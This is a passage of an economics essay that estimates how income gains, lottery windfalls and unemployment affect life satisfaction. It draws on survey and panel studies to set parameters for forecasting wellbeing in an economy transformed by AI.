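A higher standard makes people less satisfied in the first formula, but in the second it changes only the number they give. The Cantril ladder is prone to this change in reporting because its top step represents the best possible life for you, and a person's idea of that life can change as medicine, travel and technology improve.

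The forecast depends heavily on whether comparison or rescaling explains the flat trend. If it is comparison, a country that doubles its income with the help of AI gains almost no wellbeing. If it is rescaling, people's lives get better by their own standards, but survey scores don't reflect it.

### Correcting for a changing scale

Prati and Senik estimate rescaling by comparing the life ratings people gave at the time with later recollections of the same period. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average on the Cantril ladder. In 1964, a new sample rated their present lives at 6.81 on average and their lives five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.66 lower than the rating given in 1959.

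Some of the 0.66 gap could come from faulty memory. To measure this, Prati and Senik asked a sample of Americans to rate their lives in January 2024, then asked them two weeks later where they had stood at the time of the first rating. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points lower on average, and two weeks is too short for the meaning of the scale to change much. Subtracting 0.12 from 0.66 leaves 0.54 as the effect of rescaling.

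This number can be used to correct the 1964 score in two ways. If the whole ladder moved up by 0.54, the 1964 score of 6.81 equals 7.35 on the 1959 ladder. If the bottom stayed in place and the steps got bigger, 6.58 old steps equal 6.04 new ones, so each new step is 1.09 times as large and 6.81 becomes 7.42. Reported satisfaction rose by 0.23 points in those five years, while corrected satisfaction rose by 0.77 with the first method and 0.84 with the second.

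Prati and Senik do this for each five-year period up to 2004–2008 and link the corrections, much as statisticians link yearly inflation rates into a price index. By the last period, corrected satisfaction is about twice its 1959 level if the ladder moved up, and about two and a half times that level if the steps grew. On a ladder with 1959-sized steps, the average American in 2008 would have stood at 17.2. Real GDP per head almost tripled over the same years. Reported satisfaction shows no clear trend after allowing for two changes in the source of the surveys.

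A forecaster cannot take β from this corrected series. Satisfaction rises by about 6 to 10 points while log income rises by about one unit, so β would be about 6 to 10, or 15 to 25 times the value for individuals. Rescaling over time cannot explain so large a gap, because people who answer on the same day have had the same half-century of progress to reset their scales. Either most of the corrected rise comes from things other than income, such as longer lives, more schooling and wider civil rights, or the correction is too large.

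The memory adjustment is a likely source of error. Prati and Senik assume that people underrate their past by the same 0.12 whether they look back two weeks or five years. They tested this by asking people in Britain to recall their income, and the average error was the same after one year as after two. But income is easier to remember than satisfaction, and the test covered only two years. They also show that corrected satisfaction still rises if the error is five times as large (0.6). However, the average gap between the original and the remembered rating across the nine links in the chain is about 0.8. If people underrate their lives of five years ago by that much, memory error explains the whole gap and none of it is due to rescaling.

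When Prati and Senik apply the method to individuals, the results are more modest and less consistent. In German data from the 1980s, a one-unit increase in log income is associated with 0.25 points more reported satisfaction but only 0.15 to 0.17 points more corrected satisfaction. In a British online sample from 2023–24, the correction raises the income effect from 0.4 to between 0.8 and 1.1.

Some of Prati and Senik's other evidence does suggest that rescaling is real. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the corrected figure fell by almost two points, which is easier to believe. Most people Prati and Senik asked also thought that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed over time.

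But the same answers fit the other explanations. Easterlin thought that people asked about the past recall how they lived rather than how they felt, and judge it by their current standards. An American in 1964 would remember a smaller income in 1959, find it inadequate by 1964 standards and answer 5.92, even if the 6.58 had been accurate and nobody had changed how they used the scale. A Ukrainian in 2023 would remember peace and rate 2018 highly for the same reason. Rescaling and adaptation both predict a flat series of current ratings and a lower rating of a poorer past, so more surveys of this kind cannot separate them. Separating them would require a measure of satisfaction that does not depend on people choosing a number, and nobody has one that economists accept. Prati and Senik think both processes may be at work and do not try to estimate how much each contributes.

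### When growth and satisfaction rise together

The average is flat, but countries differ widely, and satisfaction rose over the long run in most of those in Easterlin and O'Connor's test. O'Connor reviews research on what these countries had in common. Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow studied 46 countries from 1981 to 2012 and found that growth was more likely to go with rising satisfaction where income inequality was stable or falling and where social capital, meaning trust and ties between people, held up. Oishi and Kesebir found that growth did not improve happiness when inequality rose. Inequality and trust may be connected, since Sarracino and Slater found that growth reduces social trust in countries with high inequality.

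China is the closest precedent for a boom that destroys jobs. Its economy grew very fast after 1990, but life satisfaction first fell and later recovered. Easterlin and his co-authors concluded that rising unemployment and cuts to the welfare state had offset the gains from growth.

Part of the inequality result follows from measuring growth by GDP. When most of the gains go to a few people, GDP rises far more than average log income, so an economist who compared satisfaction with GDP would conclude that growth raises satisfaction only when the gains are widely shared, even if β never changed. The accounting formula already includes this effect because it uses average log income. A forecaster who also lowered β to account for unequal gains would count the effect twice. The formula leaves out resentment and lost trust, which belong with the spillovers.

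### A low, middle and high value

Three values cover most of what the evidence for a rich country allows.

| | β | Gain if every income doubles | Nearest estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.07 points | 0.11 in Easterlin's 43 countries; 0.03 in Kaiser and Vendrik's nine Western and Northern European countries | Comparison and adaptation cancel most of the gain, and flat survey answers mean flat satisfaction |
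| Middle | 0.3 | 0.21 points | 0.27 in Oparina and colleagues' rich countries over time, after adjusting for social variables | Most of the gain to an individual survives when everyone gets richer, and institutions do not change |
| High | 0.6 | 0.42 points | 0.59 in Oparina and colleagues' countries worldwide over time, after adjusting for unemployment | Rich countries benefit as much as others, and growth also brings better health and stronger social support |

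The low value is above zero because the data don't rule out a small effect, and the difference between 0 and 0.1 hardly matters, since at 0.1 even doubling every income would add only 0.07 points. The middle value is a little below the 0.39 that Oparina and colleagues find among individuals in high-income countries. It could be too high, because the panels give only 0.06 to 0.08 for Britain and Australia and about 0.2 for Germany, though reporting errors may explain some of the gap. The Gallup estimates may also be too high because, as O'Connor notes, the ladder question may make people think more about wealth and power than an ordinary life satisfaction question does.

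Estimates larger than 0.6 are poor choices for the formula. The 1.21 for rich countries, which is not adjusted for population characteristics, includes the benefit of falling unemployment during a boom, which the formula counts separately. The β of 1 implied by the "100 years" estimate comes from a test that includes post-communist recoveries.

A forecaster who believes in rescaling has a reason to use a higher value from the table. If people will feel better off but rate their lives by a stricter standard, 0.1 may predict the survey answers correctly and still understate how satisfied people are. The forecaster has to decide whether to predict the survey answers or satisfaction itself. The right value also depends on the date, because satisfaction follows income more closely over a few years than over decades. A boom that peaks in 2030 may fit the middle or high value at first and move towards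 the low one later.

All three values apply to national averages. For one person who loses income while the neighbours keep theirs, 0.4 is still the better estimate, because that person suffers both from having less and from falling behind. If β is low because people compare their incomes, the neighbours gain a little in rank, so the national average falls by less than that person's loss alone would lower it.

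## Estimating what a windfall is worth to one person

The β of 0.4 for individuals comes from comparing richer people with poorer ones, who may also differ in ways that surveys do not measure. Following the same people over time removes the differences that stay constant, but a pay rise often comes with a promotion, which also brings higher status and a heavier workload. Lottery prizes avoid both problems because only chance decides who wins among people with the same number of tickets in the same draw. If the winners are more satisfied years later, the money is the likely reason.

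### The 1978 study

The idea that lottery winners are no happier than anyone else goes back to *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978). The study compared 22 big winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, found through phone books. The winners were not significantly happier, and they took less pleasure in everyday events. Brickman and colleagues had predicted both results because they expected ordinary pleasures to seem dull next to winning a fortune, and people to get used to whatever the money bought.

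Kim and Oswald (2019), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, point out that Brickman and colleagues did not adjust for education, although 32% of the winners had no educational qualifications, against 18% of the comparison group. They also suspect that the winners who agreed to an interview were not typical. But the main weakness is the small sample. The winners scored 0.18 points higher on a happiness scale from 0 to 5, which Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, convert to 0.16 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.30. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.4 to 0.75 standard deviations, or roughly from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.4 on a 0–10 scale.

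Later studies had more winners, but most lacked data on how many tickets people had bought. Someone who spends 1,000 dollars on tickets and wins 1,000 dollars is no richer, and people who buy more tickets win more often, so a researcher who counts only prizes will underestimate the effect of money. Kim and Oswald asked 5,626 Singaporeans, aged 60 on average, about both their winnings and their ticket spending. Those who played had spent an average of 1,687 Singapore dollars on tickets in the past year and had won 353, and most of the prizes were too small to change anyone's life. Winning more was associated with greater life satisfaction only after accounting for ticket spending, and the difference was about 0.003 points on a five-point scale for each one-unit rise in log winnings.

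### Swedish winners up to 22 years later

In a 2020 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Lindqvist and colleagues solved the ticket problem by comparing only people with the same chance of winning each amount.

Some of the winners Lindqvist and colleagues studied came from Kombi, a subscription lottery with about 500,000 members. They matched each person who won at least a million kronor (about 145,000 dollars) with four non-winning subscribers of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month. The other winners came from Triss, a scratch card that sends some of its winners to a television show to draw their prize. Some drew a lump sum of 7,000 to 700,000 dollars, and others drew a monthly payment of 1,400 to 7,000 dollars for 10 to 50 years. For Triss, they compared people who had won the same type of prize in the same year under the same rules, so that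 only luck determined the amount.

In autumn 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draws, Statistics Sweden sent all the winners and controls a questionnaire. The letter did not mention lotteries, so it did not prompt people to think about their win. Replies covered 3,362 of the 4,840 wins and controls, and people with bigger prizes were neither more nor less likely to reply. Lindqvist and colleagues published their analysis plan before they received the answers, so they could not choose the measures that gave the most striking results.

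| Measure | Scale | Effect of 100,000 dollars after tax, in standard deviations | In points on that scale | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0–10 | 0.037 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0–10 | 0.016 | 0.03 | No |
| Mental health | 12–48 | 0.013 | 0.07 | No |
| Satisfaction with finances | 1–6 | 0.067 | 0.09 | Yes |

*Source: Lindqvist and colleagues. Points calculated from their standard deviations.*

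The gain in life satisfaction is real but small. A prize worth more than two years of the median household's income in the sample (47,000 dollars a year) raised satisfaction by 0.07 points. Most of the gain seems to come from feeling better about money. When Lindqvist and colleagues hold satisfaction with finances constant, the effect on life satisfaction shrinks by 73%. They found no clear effect on satisfaction with health, friends, relatives, home, neighbourhood or Swedish society, and only weak evidence of one on satisfaction with spare time. This fits records showing that winners spent their prizes slowly and put much of the money into safe investments.

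The questions about happiness and life satisfaction are worded similarly and the answers are closely correlated (0.86), but the prize had a significantly larger effect on life satisfaction. A forecast that counts mood should therefore give less weight to extra income and also count a smaller harm from unemployment.

The study found no sign of adaptation, one of the explanations for the Easterlin paradox. Those who won before 2005 had gained 0.11 points per 100,000 dollars and those who won later only 0.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, because nobody randomised the year of the win. Still, the gain was clear more than a decade later, which makes adaptation a less likely reason for flat national trends. Comparison and rescaling remain possible explanations.

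The result has two weak points, the first of which is that it depends on a few hundred people. Leaving out the 415 prizes above 200,000 dollars would remove 91% of the variation that Lindqvist and colleagues use. Leaving out only the prizes above 580,000 dollars lowers the estimate for life satisfaction from 0.037 to 0.029 standard deviations, which is no longer statistically significant.

Among the Triss winners, a lump sum raised life satisfaction by 0.12 points per 100,000 dollars, while a monthly prize of the same value had almost no effect, although it did make people more satisfied with their finances. This difference could be due to chance, because Lindqvist and colleagues compared subgroups in 20 ways and found two differences, when they would expect about one by chance. Monthly prizes were also larger on average, and extra money probably adds less when a prize is already large. But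 a government that paid people who had lost their work to AI would probably pay them monthly, so the result is a reason for caution about how much such payments would raise life satisfaction.

### From a prize to β

A prize is wealth, while β measures the effect of income, so the conversion depends on how quickly people spend the money. Lindqvist and colleagues assume that they spread it over 20 years and earn 2% interest on what is left. On that assumption, 100,000 dollars provides 5,996 dollars a year. For the median household, income rises from 47,000 to 52,996 dollars, and log income by 0.12. Life satisfaction rises by 0.037 standard deviations, and one standard deviation in this sample is 1.93 points. Dividing the gain in points by the gain in log income gives β:

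**β = (0.037 × 1.93) ÷ ln(52,996 ÷ 47,000) = 0.071 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 0.6**

Larger prizes give a higher β. At the same rate, a 400,000-dollar prize adds 0.29 points, four times as many as a 100,000-dollar prize, but it raises log income by only 0.41, so β is 0.69. Lindqvist and colleagues use each winner's own income and prize and get 0.377 standard deviations per unit of log income. This is a β of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.25.

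They also calculated β the usual way, by comparing richer and poorer people in the same survey. They adjusted for age and sex and included only people who had won less than 20,000 dollars, so that the prizes would hardly affect the result. This gives 0.92, which is not significantly higher than 0.73. In Sweden, then, comparing rich and poor people gives roughly the right answer for life satisfaction, but for happiness it gives an effect 2.5 times as large as the one from the prizes.

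The comparison between people also predicts the effect of the prizes less accurately for people on low incomes. In the poorest third of the sample, it implies that an extra 10,000 dollars a year raises life satisfaction by 0.41 points, but the prizes raised it by only 0.16. Poorer Swedes must therefore be less satisfied partly for reasons that money does not quickly change.

The Swedish figures are much higher than the 0.4 from Gallup partly because Lindqvist and colleagues averaged household income over eleven years. A single year's survey answer contains errors and temporary ups and downs, which make income look less important than it is. Oparina and colleagues also adjusted for health, which would make their estimate too low if money improves health. However, *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits*, which uses the same Swedish survey, found no significant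 link between prize size and long-term health, so adjusting for health probably introduces little bias in a country with public health care.

The estimate of β also depends on how quickly winners are assumed to spend the money. If they spread 100,000 dollars over the 29 years that the median winner had left before age 80, they would have about 4,500 dollars a year to spend, and β for the median household would be nearly 0.8 instead of 0.6. If they spent it in ten years, β would be 0.34. Ten years seems too short, since the prizes were still raising satisfaction after that.

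For one person's income, 0.4 remains a reasonable central value, with 0.2 and 0.7 as low and high values. The Swedish estimate is higher, but it relies on a few hundred large winners in one country, and 0.4 lies well inside its interval. The panel estimates of 0.06 to 0.08 for Britain and Australia fall outside that interval. The countries may differ, but the gap supports the suspicion that errors in reported income make panel estimates too low.

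### British, Dutch and German prizes, and gifts of 10,000 dollars

Gardner and Oswald (2006), in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, used a panel survey of British households in which 137 people had won between 1,000 and 120,000 pounds. They measured mental strain with the General Health Questionnaire, which has twelve questions on topics such as sleep, worry and confidence, and scored it from 0 to 36, with higher scores meaning more strain. In the year of the win, strain rose by about half a point more among these winners than among people who had won little or nothing. Two years after the win, the winners' strain was 1.2 points lower than two years before it, while strain in the other groups had risen by 0.2. The relative improvement of 1.4 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

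That is a large effect for prizes that averaged about 4,300 pounds, with a median of less than 2,000. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, 100,000 dollars would improve mental health by almost three standard deviations, more than 200 times the Swedish estimate. A follow-up by Apouey and Clark has the same problem. In a larger British sample, winners of more than 500 pounds were 0.08 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives two years later, or about 0.15 points on a 0–10 scale. Their prizes averaged about 3,100 pounds, which at the Swedish rate should have added less than 0.01 points.

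Lindqvist and colleagues think the British studies were too small. Even if the true effect on mental health were as large as the Swedish data allow, each study would have had only a 5–7% chance of a significant result, and any significant result would overstate the effect at least fivefold. Gardner and Oswald also had no record of how often people played the lottery. Like the Swedish results, the British ones point to a benefit from money, but they are unreliable for estimating its size.

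In the Netherlands, the Postcode Lottery picks a postcode each week and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders there. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues studied 223 households that had won an average of about 16,700 euros. Six months later, their happiness had changed by −0.02 points per 10,000 euros on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.05. Based on the Swedish estimate for happiness, the gain would be less than 0.01 points, far too small for a study of this size to detect.

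The economist Blattman quotes the paper's finding that a household becomes almost seven percentage points more likely to buy a car in the six months after its next-door neighbour wins. People may therefore spend more to keep up when those around them get richer, but buying a car does not show that they feel worse about their lives.

Oswald and Winkelmann's *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* found in German panel data that wins make people more satisfied with their income. Kim and Oswald describe the German evidence on general wellbeing as positive in that study but mixed in another.

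*Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) reports the most direct experiment, in which two wealthy donors gave 10,000 dollars to each of 200 people in seven countries, including Kenya, Indonesia, Canada and the United States. Recipients were chosen at random, and a comparison group got nothing. Recipients were happier over the following six months. The gains were three times as large in the lower-income countries as in the higher-income ones, but they were still detectable among people with household incomes of up to 123,000 dollars. People were spending the money during those six months, so the experiment provides little evidence about the years after, which the Swedish survey covers. Trials of monthly payments test a different kind of support, closer to what a government might provide.

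### What winners do about work

Large lottery prizes in Sweden do not lead many winners to stop working, as they should if people worked only for money. Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners earned about 1.20 dollars less in the following year for every 100 dollars they had won. A prize of 100,000 dollars lowered earnings by about 1,200 dollars, or 3.6% of the sample's average. If the whole drop came from people with average pay giving up work, about 3.6% of winners who worked would have stopped. If instead everyone worked a little less at the same hourly pay, each would have cut about an hour and a half from a 40-hour week.

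*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) estimates that each extra dollar of unearned income reduces a person's lifetime earnings by 11 cents on average. In a later version, the figure runs from 17 cents for someone aged 20 to 4 cents for someone aged 60. Lottery winners' earnings fall immediately and stay lower, and they fall by more than their spouses' earnings do.

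In the United States, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed lottery players in Massachusetts and also found about 11 cents. But *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records and finds that a household earns about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. The two figures are not measured in the same way, but the gap is wide enough that a forecaster should not assume Americans would respond to a generous public payment as mildly as Swedes do.

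We can't tell from the Swedish figures whether people value their jobs for more than the pay, because most prizes were too small for the winners to afford to stop working. A payment of 6,000 dollars a year cannot replace a salary of 34,000. At the Swedish rate, a prize of a million dollars would lower average earnings by about a third.

Nearly all the winners with jobs kept them, so the lottery estimate of β includes almost none of the effect of leaving work. β should exclude that effect because the accounting formula counts joblessness in a separate term. The estimate does include the benefit of the extra free time that some winners gained by working less.

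### Whether money stops mattering at high incomes

The claim that more money stops helping above about 75,000 dollars a year is about mood, and Kahneman's later work with Killingsworth and Mellers found that it held only for the least happy fifth of people. Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, explain how two careful studies reached different results.

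Kahneman and Deaton used a survey that asked people whether they had felt emotions such as happiness or sadness the day before, and people could answer only yes or no. Anyone who said yes to happiness and no to sadness already had the best possible score. Since most well-off people answered that way, the survey could identify miserable people but could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth instead prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones at various times of day to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. Across about 1.7 million answers, average mood kept rising with log income. Kahneman, Killingsworth and Mellers analyzed these answers together and also found that among the happiest people, mood rose faster at high incomes.

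If wellbeing rises steadily with log income, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with 40,000 dollars as to someone with 400,000. Capra and Kniesner nevertheless conclude from this that an extra dollar is worth no less to the rich than to the poor, which would remove one argument for redistribution. For that to be true, each doubling of income would have to add twice as much wellbeing as the one before. Even an accelerating rise among the happiest people need not be that steep.

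Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, extended the comparison to people worth millions or billions of dollars. They rated their life satisfaction between about 5.5 and 6 on a 1–7 scale, compared with roughly 4.6 for people earning about $100,000 a year and just over 4 for those earning $15,000 to $30,000. On a 0–10 scale, these ratings are about 8, 6 and a little over 5, respectively.

All these are associations, and they are harder to interpret at the highest incomes. Confident, healthy and energetic people may be more likely to build a fortune, and might have been satisfied without it. Some wealthy people inherited their money and others ran companies, so they differ from salaried people in more than income. The Swedish lotteries could in principle separate the effect of money from that of character, but they provide little evidence about the rich. In the top third of players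 by income, an extra 10,000 dollars a year raised life satisfaction by 0.09 points, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be zero or twice as large. Those players were well off by Swedish standards but seldom rich.

Forecasters have no good reason to assume that income stops adding to life satisfaction above some level. The limited data on rich people suggest that, if anything, the log curve understates the value of high incomes.

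### When everybody wins at once

Lindqvist and colleagues say that their study cannot settle the argument about the Easterlin paradox, because a lottery winner becomes richer both in absolute terms and relative to other people. People comparing themselves with others is one reason β may be lower for a whole country than the 0.4 for one person.

Prices also limit how well a lottery winner's gain predicts the effect of everyone becoming richer. A winner can outbid others for a house in a better neighbourhood. If every household had twice the money, the number of houses there would stay the same and their prices would rise. AI might make manufactured goods and many services very cheap, but it would not add land in central Stockholm. Adjusting incomes for average prices captures part of this effect, though less of it for people who spend much of their income on housing.

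Lottery wins are in one respect a better guide to a future with AI than pay rises are, because a public payment financed by the profits of AI companies would also be unearned. Lindqvist and colleagues suggest that unearned money may have a different effect from wages, and that their results are most relevant to proposals such as a basic income. However, lottery winners get their prize on top of a job, and few would see it as a sign that nobody needs them.

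The lottery evidence also covers only gains in money, while the first people affected by automation may be those who lose it. If people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, the 0.4 estimate understates the harm to a laid-off worker whose household income falls by half. With an estimate of 0.7, that fall would lower wellbeing by 0.49 points instead of 0.28.

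## Estimating what unemployment costs and how long the cost lasts

Surveys suggest that δ, the harm of losing a job apart from the lost income, is usually larger than the harm from the lost income.

*Unemployment and happiness*, an IZA World of Labor review that concentrates on Germany, reports raw gaps in life satisfaction between unemployed and employed people. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year, unemployed people rated their lives 1.3 points lower on average than employed people did between 1984 and 2011. Across 21 European countries, the gap ranged from 0.5 to about 2.5 points. These gaps overstate δ because they include the effect of lost income and because some unemployed people were already less satisfied before they lost their jobs.

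### Whether the unhappiness came first

Unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, combined 29 studies that followed people over time. Unemployment predicted lower wellbeing later, but low wellbeing predicted later unemployment even more strongly. Gedikli and colleagues suggest that low wellbeing weakens people's efforts to find work, and that employers may turn away applicants with mental health problems.

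*Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) used six yearly interviews with West German men aged 20 to 64, starting in 1984, to examine how much of the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed men existed before job loss. In the first year, employed men rated their lives at 7.6 on average and unemployed men at 5.6. Men who had a job that year but lost it later already averaged 7.3, which was 0.3 points below employed men as a whole and a small part of the two-point gap.

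Winkelmann and Winkelmann then compared each man's answers from one year to the next:

| Change between two interviews | Number of cases | Average change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Employed both times | 12,544 | −0.10 |
| Employed, then unemployed | 312 | −1.19 |
| Unemployed, then employed | 274 | +1.12 |
| Unemployed both times | 395 | −0.06 |
| Employed, then out of the labour force | 255 | −0.40 |

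Job loss was associated with a fall of about 1.1 points, after subtracting the 0.10-point fall among men who kept their jobs. A gloomy temperament cannot explain this difference.

Some of the men may still have become unhappy first, for example because they came to hate their jobs and quit. Winkelmann and Winkelmann therefore compared men who had left by choice with men who had not. Satisfaction fell by 0.89 points among those who had left by choice and by 1.40 among those who had not. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if unhappy men who quit were causing the average fall in satisfaction.

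Company closures are a better test of whether losing a job lowers wellbeing. According to *Job displacement and subjective well-being*, Kassenboehmer and Haisken-DeNew used closures in the German panel to exclude people who had quit because they disliked their jobs. IZA World of Labor's review concludes that studies of closures and mass layoffs largely confirm the earlier findings, so losing the job probably causes most of the fall in wellbeing that follows.

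### The fall begins before the job ends

People often see a layoff coming. In 2008, Clark, Diener and colleagues, in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, measured how far ahead satisfaction starts to fall, using twenty years of the German panel and more than 130,000 interviews with West Germans aged 16 to 60. They observed 1,087 men and 1,019 women entering unemployment. Their model has the following form:

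**Life satisfaction = the person's own usual level + effects of income, health, family and other circumstances + effect of the time spent unemployed so far**

Including the first term means the model compares each person with themselves at other times. In a second version, Clark and colleagues replaced the time already spent unemployed with the time left before unemployment begins. Men who would become unemployed within a year were 0.27 points less satisfied than usual while they still had a job, and some of the loss appeared as much as four years ahead. Women were 0.23 points less satisfied in the year before unemployment, with no clear effect earlier.

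A survey that compares this year's answer with last year's will therefore miss some of the harm, and a monthly survey will miss more, because the earlier answer was already low. In Lawes and colleagues' study of German closures and mass layoffs, life satisfaction fell by 4.7 points out of 100 between the last month in work and the first month out of it, relative to workers who kept their jobs. That is 0.47 points on the 0–10 scale (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.84). The fall was 0.61 when the comparison was limited to pairs of people with similar characteristics. Everyone in the study already knew that their job was at risk, so these figures leave out any earlier fall in life satisfaction while people waited to learn whether they would be laid off.

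The sample may not be typical. Lawes and colleagues invited nearly 128,000 jobseekers, and 1,540 took part, partly because the researchers excluded a third of the eligible people at random for another purpose. Among people whose jobs were at risk for reasons other than closures and mass layoffs, the fall was 0.24 points and could be due to chance.

### People do not get used to unemployment

Most bad events hurt less with time. Clark and colleagues found that widows and widowers returned to their usual satisfaction after about two years, and divorced people also recovered fully. If unemployment worked the same way, δ would shrink the longer people went without work, and a society in which many people never worked again might lose little wellbeing in the long run.

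Clark and colleagues tested this by estimating a separate effect for each year of unemployment, using only people who were still unemployed. Their model compares everyone with people outside the labour force, so the table adds the difference between that group and employed people to show the gap between employed and unemployed people.

| Time unemployed | Men: points below employed | Women: points below employed |
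|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 1–2 years | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| 2–3 years | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 3–4 years | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 4–5 years | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| 5 years or more | 0.75 | 0.17 |

*Source: calculated from Clark and colleagues' coefficients.*

Men lose about one point in the first year and about as much in the fifth. Their loss is smaller after five years, which weakly suggests adaptation, but few men stayed unemployed that long and the estimate is imprecise. Women lose less throughout. Their loss may fade after four years, but Clark and colleagues warn against reading much into this result because they had so few long-term unemployed women.

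Other researchers agree about men. Lucas and colleagues (2004) analysed the German panel with a different statistical model and concluded that adaptation to unemployment is incomplete at best. *Back to Baseline in Britain* (Clark and Georgellis, 2010) applied the German method to about 100,000 interviews from the British Household Panel Survey, conducted from 1996 to 2006, which measured satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. Men were still significantly less satisfied after five or more years of unemployment, apart from an unexplained blip after three to four years. Women were less satisfied for at least two years, after which the sample was too small to draw a conclusion. Results on the General Health Questionnaire, the measure of mental strain used in the British lottery studies, were much the same. The 2013 version of the paper, with two more years of data, also found that people adapt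 to marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child, but not to unemployment.

In monthly data on people who lost their jobs through closures or mass layoffs, Lawes and colleagues found no recovery of life satisfaction in the months that followed. A forecaster can reasonably use the same δ for every year a person remains unemployed.

Nearly all of this evidence, however, comes from people who were unemployed while most others around them worked. Whether people would adapt if joblessness became normal depends on why unemployment lowers wellbeing, and we can't determine that from these panels.

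### How much of the loss is lost income

Winkelmann and Winkelmann cite estimates that German workers lost 40% to 50% of their income when they became unemployed. At a β of 0.4, a household whose income fell by that much would lose 0.20 to 0.28 points. The men in their study lost 1.19 points in all, so lost income would account for about a fifth of the drop.

*Happiness and unemployment* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1995), an earlier study of the same panel, similarly found that well under a quarter of the loss in wellbeing came from lower income. Winkelmann and Winkelmann concluded that income support does very little to reduce the harm of unemployment. The 1998 study compared each man with himself over time, adjusted for household income after taxes and benefits, and also found that lost income mattered much less than unemployment itself.

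These estimates may understate the role of income, because errors in reported incomes shrink the effect measured in panel data. If β is 0.7, as in the Swedish lottery data, the same fall in income would lower wellbeing by 0.36 to 0.49 points, or 30% to 40% of the total loss. But a household loses a smaller share of its income if the worker's partner also earns, which would lower these figures. Lost income probably accounts for 10% to 40% of the wellbeing loss in Germany.

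The same problem affects Clark and colleagues' results. They adjusted for household income, but in their model an extra 1,000 a month raises a man's satisfaction by only 0.003 points, so the adjustment removes almost none of the effect of lost income. Their figure of 0.99 for men therefore probably still includes most of that effect, which makes it too high to use as δ without a correction.

Some evidence suggests that δ could be close to zero for people who are comfortably off. Using the German panel, Luo reported that unemployed people who do not suffer material deprivation may see no fall in life satisfaction. If this were true of most people, governments could prevent nearly all the harm of automation with money.

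However, people who can still afford what they need after losing a job differ from those who cannot. They may have more savings, a partner who earns well, or more confidence that they will find work again. Comparing them with poorer unemployed people would then attribute the effect of better prospects to money. Luo's finding is a reason to include a low value of δ in a forecast, but it does not outweigh the panel studies, in which the loss remains large after adjusting for income.

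### Scars after people return to work

Adaptation among people who are still unemployed is a separate question from scarring among people who have found a job or retired. Someone might feel just as bad after three years without work as after one, and still recover completely when they start a new job.

The men in Winkelmann and Winkelmann's table who found work seem to have recovered almost fully, since they gained 1.12 points, nearly as much as others lost. Over a longer period the recovery looks less complete. IZA World of Labor's review follows 3,053 Germans who were unemployed at one yearly interview and employed throughout the four years on either side. Their satisfaction rose again when they found work, but after four years it was still below its earlier level. They may have still felt insecure or taken worse jobs than the ones they lost.

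Layoffs on their own seem to have no lasting effect on satisfaction. Clark and colleagues found that being dismissed or losing a job in a plant closure lowered satisfaction only in the year it happened and the year before. Unemployment could still cause lasting harm, known as scarring, if the damage comes from time spent without work, because many laid-off workers find another job quickly. If so, AI-driven layoffs would do much less lasting harm in a fast-growing economy where people found new jobs within weeks than in one where they searched for a year. However, Lawes and colleagues cite studies both for and against scarring.

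*The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* covers 355 East Germans from Saxony who were about 17 when the country reunified. By 1996, when they were 23, half had experienced unemployment. In all 16 surveys up to 2016, people who had never been unemployed were the most satisfied with their lives and those who had been unemployed repeatedly were the least, even though only 2% were out of work by 2016. Some of the difference may have existed before anyone lost a job. But this cohort entered the labour market during an economic collapse, so it is a closer match for young workers shut out by AI than middle-aged employees who lose steady jobs would be.

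Past unemployment can lower wellbeing even after retirement. In *I Can't Forget about U*, Clark and Lepinteur (2024) studied the working histories of 47,795 retired people over 65 in 29 countries, nearly all European. They measured wellbeing with twelve questions about quality of life in old age, such as how often people look forward to each day or feel left out. Retirees who had once been unemployed for six months or more scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than others with a similar childhood, education and length of career. The gap was still 0.14 after Clark and Lepinteur also adjusted for present income, health and whether the person lived with a partner, so most of it does not come from poverty, illness or loneliness in old age. This remaining gap was slightly larger than the one between people with and without a partner at home.

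The scar was larger for people who had been unemployed more often, at 0.06 standard deviations after one spell, 0.10 after two and 0.19 after three or more. It was nearly as large for unemployment before the age of 30 as for unemployment between 30 and 50. It seemed to shrink by about 44% after five years of retirement, though the evidence for this is weak.

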